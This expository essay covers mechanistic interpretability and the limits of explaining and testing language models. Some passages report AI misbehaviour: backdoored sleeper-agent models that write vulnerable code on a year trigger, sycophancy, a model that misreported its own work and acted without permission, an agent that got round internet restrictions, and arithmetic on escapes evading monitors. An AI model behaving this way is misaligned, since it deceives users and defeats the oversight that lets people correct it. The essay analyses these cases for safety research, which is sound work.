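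Researchers asked Haiku, a language model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the total at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the usual method of carrying the 1.

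The researchers wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them, so it doesn't show that they had explained a quarter of Haiku. They said that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method also holds fixed which earlier words the attention heads draw on, so a graph can't explain why they drew on "Dallas". And a graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way. The California experiment helps with this last problem because it changed the original model.

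Some later work has gone deeper into narrower tasks. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic explained how Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve, much as the small network represents numbers on a circle. Attention heads compare this position with one for the line width, which indicates how much room is left. The team also used the explanation to find strings of characters that disrupted the count.

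Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One of the models has to close a piece of text in the programming language Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons detect the quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head then copies the kind to the end. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The explanations are unusually clear, but hardly anyone would choose to use models of this kind, because they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones with the same abilities.

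Nobody can say how much of any large language model has been explained. Barez and colleagues point out that it is hard to estimate how much an explanation leaves out, because nobody understands the missing parts. They also warn that a circuit may be sufficient for every example in a test but miss rare cases and backup routes. They advise researchers to report which parts of a network they examined, so that readers don't take a failure to find a circuit as proof that none exists. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations or settle for useful partial ones.

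### Levels of explanation

In his book *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that we need to understand at three levels any system that processes information. The computational level is what the system does and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows, and the implementational level is how physical parts carry out those steps. For example, a cash register adds prices to find what a shopper owes. It might add them digit by digit from the right, using either gears or transistors.

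On this view, a network can be completely explained at one level but not at another. The researchers knew the purpose of Nanda's network because they chose it. They gave a good account of its algorithm, but Yip's team was right that they hadn't fully explained how the neurons carry it out. Jonas and Kording had complete data about the chip's transistors but learned little from it about the levels above.

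Marr's levels don't settle how abstractly to describe an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues describe the Clock and the Pizza in enough detail that they count as different algorithms, while McCracken and colleagues describe them more abstractly, as two versions of the same one. As with Ross's class I neurons, the more abstract account explains what the networks have in common, and the more detailed one explains why some of them have trouble with opposite numbers.

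In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to stop looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. They note that when researchers train a substitute with more features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. Many in the field take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the right features. Williams and colleagues compare the broad and narrow features to a cell and its molecules, which are both real parts of an animal. They recommend judging each way of dividing a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and change it.

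This is good advice about explanations at different levels, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations that contradict each other. If the Clock account of a network implies that its scores don't depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and the Pizza account implies that they do, at most one can be right about that network, even if each is useful to somebody.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give more specific advice about what different kinds of evidence can show. Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, Nanda's network placed its inputs on six circles, but its later parts made significant use of only five. Showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does, as with the Donkey Kong transistors. And even if we know what each part does, we may not know how the parts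 depend on one another. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same across networks, which may appear only at a more abstract level, and treating the choice of level as a hypothesis to revise if the evidence supports a different one.

Explaining a network does not by itself explain the phenomenon it was trained on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a network can predict a phenomenon perfectly, and researchers can describe the network perfectly, without anyone learning how the phenomenon works. At most, the description is a testable how-possibly account. Haiku's two routes to 95 might suggest an experiment on how people add in their heads, but only people's answers, mistakes and timing could show whether anyone adds that way.

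## Building and relying on AI systems that are only partly understood

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By contrast, someone who programs a machine to do a calculation tries to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment. Turing had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he didn't consider the experiment a success because his teaching methods were too unorthodox.

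People who build language models today are in much the same position as Turing's teacher. They choose:

- the architecture, which is how many neurons the network has and how they connect;
- the objective, which is a formula for how wrong an output is;
- the data, which at first is mostly text from books and the internet.

The usual objective depends on how much probability the network gave to the word that came next. If a text continues with "Austin" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.69. In later stages, the training program may instead reward answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

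Training determines everything else, including how the network gets from input to output. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. For instance, Nanda's team studied a small network that learned to add numbers by placing them on circles, a method nobody had programmed into it.

### Whether people must understand intelligence to build it

In "Artificial Addition" (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a world where people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators hold huge tables of facts, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", which experts type in by hand. The experts want a machine that can add any two numbers. They suggest longer tables, programs that learn from examples, artificial neurons and simulated evolution, but nobody suggests finding out what addition is. Yudkowsky thought many researchers in artificial intelligence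 were making the same mistake by trying to work around their ignorance of how intelligence works.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew almost the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first. But simpler programs that used more computing to search through possibilities or learn from data eventually did better. In 1997, for example, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. This disappointed researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

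Addition is a good test of Yudkowsky's story. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI gave sums to GPT-3, a network they had trained only to predict text. After seeing a few examples, it got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and only about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so it can't have been looking up most of the answers. It had found some way to do sums it hadn't seen before, which is what the experts in the story hoped a learning program would do.

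Unlike the people in Yudkowsky's story, GPT-3's builders knew what addition is, but they didn't use that knowledge to build the model. Networks have since learned to do things that nobody could write instructions for. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems can now solve research-level mathematics problems, though they have also made mistakes as basic as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Yudkowsky could hardly reply that such systems aren't really intelligent, since his story makes fun of philosophers who say that calculators only simulate addition.

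People can therefore build a machine that has an ability without understanding that ability. They do need to understand something about learning, and Sutton's lesson can make that sound easier than it was. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Early transformers used a separate code for each position in a text, which didn't work well for very long texts. More computing alone would not have solved this. Researchers studied what the networks had learned and designed better codes, which helped later models handle much longer texts.

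Builders can also predict some results they cannot explain. In 2020 another team at OpenAI estimated that, given enough data, a language model's error is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. A network ten times as large should therefore have an error about 16 per cent lower. Nguyen argues that regularities like this have reduced the need for explanation, because a company can improve its models by making them bigger. He adds that AI developers often rely on testing instead of prior understanding, whereas aircraft engineers test designs they already have a theory about.

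### Capable systems that do the wrong thing

Builders can know that a network's error will fall without knowing how the network will reduce it. Nguyen describes image classifiers that were much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can do well in training by using the background. The builders wanted it to recognise cows, but they had trained it only to label the photographs correctly.

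Something similar can happen when developers train a model on people's opinions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of another reward that had limited flattery.

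Given this kind of failure, part of Yudkowsky's worry still applies. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares wrote that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, but they no longer argued that this would stop the systems from being capable. They worried that engineers can't control what a system grown this way ends up wanting. Even someone who doubts that a language model wants anything can accept that training may produce a very capable system that doesn't do what its builders intended.

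### Understanding the recipe

Konrad Kording, who had helped to study the microprocessor, and Timothy Lillicrap, a researcher at DeepMind, proposed in 2019 that people can understand a network by understanding how to make one. Their paper, *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, supports roughly this argument:

1. To understand a system, people need a description of it that is short enough to grasp.
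2. A network that recognises many kinds of object stores so much knowledge in its millions of weights that no short description can capture it.
3. The recipe for making the network is short, since the architecture, objective and learning rule fit into fewer than 100 lines of code.
4. Anyone who follows the recipe will get a network that does the task.
5. So people understand the network by understanding its recipe.

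Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the same may be true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to how brains develop and learn.

The first step is plausible, but the second is weaker because a person can use many short descriptions, one for each question. For example, one paragraph was enough to describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "Dallas" to "Austin", even though no paragraph could cover everything the model learned.

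The third step leaves out the data. AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, has about 60 million weights, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Its training set of 1.2 million photographs took up more than 100 gigabytes, hundreds of times as much. Lillicrap and Kording could reply that "over a million labelled pictures" is description enough, so nobody has to look at every photograph. But that description omits details of the photographs, such as the grass the cows are standing on.

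The fourth step is true only of the task itself. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained every copy in the same way on the same data, varying only random choices such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Scores on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

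The best and worst copies had the same recipe, so the recipe can't explain why one scored 66 per cent and the other 0. Lillicrap and Kording could add the random choices to the recipe, which would then determine every weight. But even with a list of those choices, nobody could tell which copy would fail until they had trained and tested the networks.

A network's training recipe gives a causal-history explanation, as natural selection does for the kidney. It can explain why networks trained on labelled photographs generally learn to recognise objects, or why GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI changed its rewards. To explain what one particular network does with a sentence, we need a constitutive explanation, which describes something inside the network.

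### What tests can't establish

Most people who rely on a model want to know whether it will behave well, and they can learn a lot by testing it. Suppose testers give it 3,000 tasks, chosen at random from the kind its users will set, and it never misbehaves. A model that misbehaved on one task in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, so the true rate is probably lower. But if a million people each gave it a task tomorrow, it could still misbehave hundreds of times.

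The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models that did not. When the prompt gave the year as 2023, the models wrote secure computer code, but when it gave the year as 2024, they inserted weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. The researchers then tried several standard kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the behaviour. One method, training on prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour, sometimes made the behaviour harder to detect.

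Another Anthropic team found that it could detect the behaviour with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside a network. Given one prompt that set off the bad behaviour and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. The team's colleagues had deliberately made these models deceptive, so a probe may not work so well on deception that arises by accident. The team could tell that a model was about to misbehave without knowing the complete mechanism by which it would produce the faulty code.

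Barez and colleagues argue that researchers most need mechanistic methods when they want to:

- find intentions that don't show in a model's outputs;
- understand how a model produces some behaviour;
- verify that a model lacks an ability, since tests can only confirm that it has one;
- guarantee that a model is safe on inputs unlike those in the tests.

The second is true by definition. The last two are more important, but they require the most complete knowledge. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30 per cent of a model's computations, find no circuit for deception, and conclude that the model has none. The circuit could be in the other 70 per cent. Knowing part of a model's mechanism can show that it has a dangerous ability, as a test can, but showing that it lacks one requires knowing nearly all of the mechanism.

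Barez and colleagues also ask whether anyone would still need to know a system's mechanism if its safety could be guaranteed another way. They report that researchers disagree about whether better training will eventually make this knowledge unnecessary. For now, they expect it to remain indispensable for diagnosing failures that tests miss.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had largely stopped trying to explain whole language models. He had led the best-known attempt to explain a complete network, but was disappointed by how little progress such work had made. He also thought most existing methods struggled with what matters in current systems, such as large models that carry out long tasks in complex environments.

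Nanda's team now starts from a practical problem and picks a smaller task that will show whether a method helps with it. For example, researchers might train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues can discover it, or try to predict which change to a prompt will stop a model from misbehaving. They first try simple methods, such as asking the model questions or reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and use more complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda accepts curiosity-driven exploration, but he recommends limiting how long researchers spend on it before they test their findings on such a task.

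Researchers who still aim for full understanding compare the choice to two ways of finding a mistake in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong. Or she can use a debugger to stop the program at any point and inspect everything in it, and she may discover that several of her assumptions were false. These researchers also expect future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

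They also point to recent progress. The circuit that Wang's team found in GPT-2 in 2022 included 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models OpenAI trained in 2025, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for a task of roughly similar difficulty. But OpenAI designed those models to be easy to explain, so the comparison is weak evidence of how soon anyone will explain an ordinary model.

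A harder question for the ambitious programme is what "full understanding" means. No person could remember everything a large model has learned, so a more modest aim is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, researchers would have to show that no hidden part of the network could change it, which means examining the whole network. If they settle for answers that are probably right, their aim is much closer to Nanda's.

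In 2026 Barez and colleagues took a middle position. They think developers should generally be free to release a model once it meets clear practical standards, except where the stakes are high, and that waiting for complete understanding could delay useful products without making them safer. They want mechanistic methods to be one safeguard among several. They also report that when researchers had AI agents investigate other models, agents with mechanistic tools did not clearly do better than agents that could only ask questions and study the answers.

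That result supports Nanda's practice of checking whether a method beats a simpler one. But the tools may improve, so the result doesn't refute the case for long-term research. Researchers could test lime juice without knowing about vitamin C, but chemists who wanted to make the vitamin had to find out what it was.

### The objection from complexity

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the search for mechanisms is mistaken in principle. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following each molecule of air, and psychologists explain behaviour without going neuron by neuron. Neural networks are also made of huge numbers of weakly connected parts, so Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying large-scale patterns of activity in them instead.

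They also make an argument about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, which is less than a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, probably the rare cases that simple rules don't cover, where much of the danger lies.

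They also cite the field's record. One popular method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly affect a network's output, but in one study the highlights barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a 70-billion-weight model did one task, and the parts they found performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

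The argument about size is convincing against a single short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The point about rare cases is stronger, because a short explanation isn't enough for someone who needs to know how a model will behave in every unusual situation. Gross's team found the same trade-off in networks that pick the largest of four numbers, where more compact proofs guaranteed only a lower level of accuracy.

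The weather comparison supports Hendrycks less well. Forecasters ignore single molecules, but they still use a mechanism in which the sun heats the ground, warm air rises, and moist air cools and forms clouds. With Hendrycks's preferred method, researchers also look inside the network and change what they find there. His disagreement with other researchers is therefore partly about the level at which to look for mechanisms.

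Potts, of Stanford University, responds to the general argument that neural networks are too complex to explain. He points out that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on explaining. Researchers do have an advantage over biologists because they can change any number in a network and run it again. But people built these systems by training them, so they don't know the parts as an engineer would. The microprocessor study also suggests that complete data may not be enough to understand a system.

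Potts concedes more to the critics on safety. He notes that OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery from its behaviour and corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of its circuits revealed the problem in advance or helped fix it. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop being enough as models take on more important work.

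### What tests settled about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether a model follows people's intentions. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

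The model was better in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it could complete more difficult tasks without help and was less "lazy". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to keep going when a task gets difficult.

If tests show that a model tells users it has done things that it hasn't, its developer has a good reason not to release it, even without knowing the mechanism. The organisers of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) likewise stopped giving patients flecainide because too many were dying, without first finding out how the drug killed them.

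But the tests could not show why the model gave a false account. Suppose it says it has checked a program when it hasn't. It may have lost track during a long task. It may have learned that reports of finished work earn rewards, whether or not they are true. Or something inside it may register that the check never happened while it writes the opposite. More tests could help separate these possibilities, for example by asking about the check in a short task, where there is little to lose track of. Looking inside the model could also help, especially with the third.

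What OpenAI should do next depends on why the model makes false reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. If the model loses track of what it has done, better record-keeping might fix the problem. If it has learned that false reports are rewarded, the company needs to change its rewards. And if further training only teaches the model to avoid false reports that testers can catch, its scores will improve but the problem will remain.

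A model that passes the tests may also fail in ways nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed for long tasks failed in new ways while staff were using it that summer. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. Those tests should catch similar problems but may not catch different ones.

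### Safety cases for training

Engineers in other industries often have to write a safety case as well as report test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. In Britain, operators of offshore oil platforms have had to write one since the 1990s. The rule followed an official inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people.

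On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something similar for AI. It would require structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its most advanced models. The requirement would apply long before release because a model can do harm during training. A week earlier, one of OpenAI's agents had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot.

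*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, summarizes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training for Chinese readers. The documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, confines it and monitors it. A colleague from another team writes a report looking for flaws in the argument, and any senior reviewer can veto the training. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, researchers have to look for the cause by removing or repeating parts of the training, and the company publishes what they find.

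A case of this kind can succeed without explaining how the model works, because it can rely partly on keeping the model confined. Suppose the barriers fail once in 100 escape attempts and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, only one attempt in 2,000 will succeed unnoticed. But a model able to get past the barriers may also be unusually good at avoiding the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors miss every escape, and one attempt in 100 succeeds unnoticed. The company has to know something about what the model can do to judge which figure is more accurate.

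OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation will be hard, because new and complicated behaviour appears as models become more capable. Engineers have a better understanding of how aircraft work. In 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 until it broke, at about 1.45 times the greatest load it should meet in service, short of the required 1.5. Its engineers understood the structure well enough to calculate where to add about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and regulators didn't ask them to break another wing. OpenAI has no comparable calculation for how much more training would make a model honest.

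A developer can still make progress by experiment. Removing part of the training and seeing whether the bad behaviour disappears is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it can show whether that part made a difference even if nobody can explain the finished network. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and has since introduced safety cases. Thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough, but considers it far better than earlier practice if OpenAI carries it out.

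### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Someone denied a loan by an automated system needs a different kind of explanation than a developer does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in case C-203/22.

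A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer might not be able to pay. When the customer asked how the agency had reached this result, the agency resisted explaining, partly on the grounds that its method was a trade secret.

The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, which most people could not understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to the authority or court handling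 the case, which decides how much the customer may see.

The court's suggestion is close to Woodward's idea that an explanation answers what-if questions. Suppose a bank's network rejects an application from a woman who earns 1,900 euros a month. The bank can change the income figure, run the network again and find that it would have accepted her at 2,400. This answer is true and useful, and the bank could find it without knowing anything about the network's circuits.

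But the bank may also tell her the truth about her income while leaving out a fact she might want to challenge. Suppose the network would have accepted her on her present income if she had lived in a different postcode. The same law gives her a right to contest the decision, and to do that effectively she needs to know that her address counted against her, though she doesn't need a list of the network's weights.
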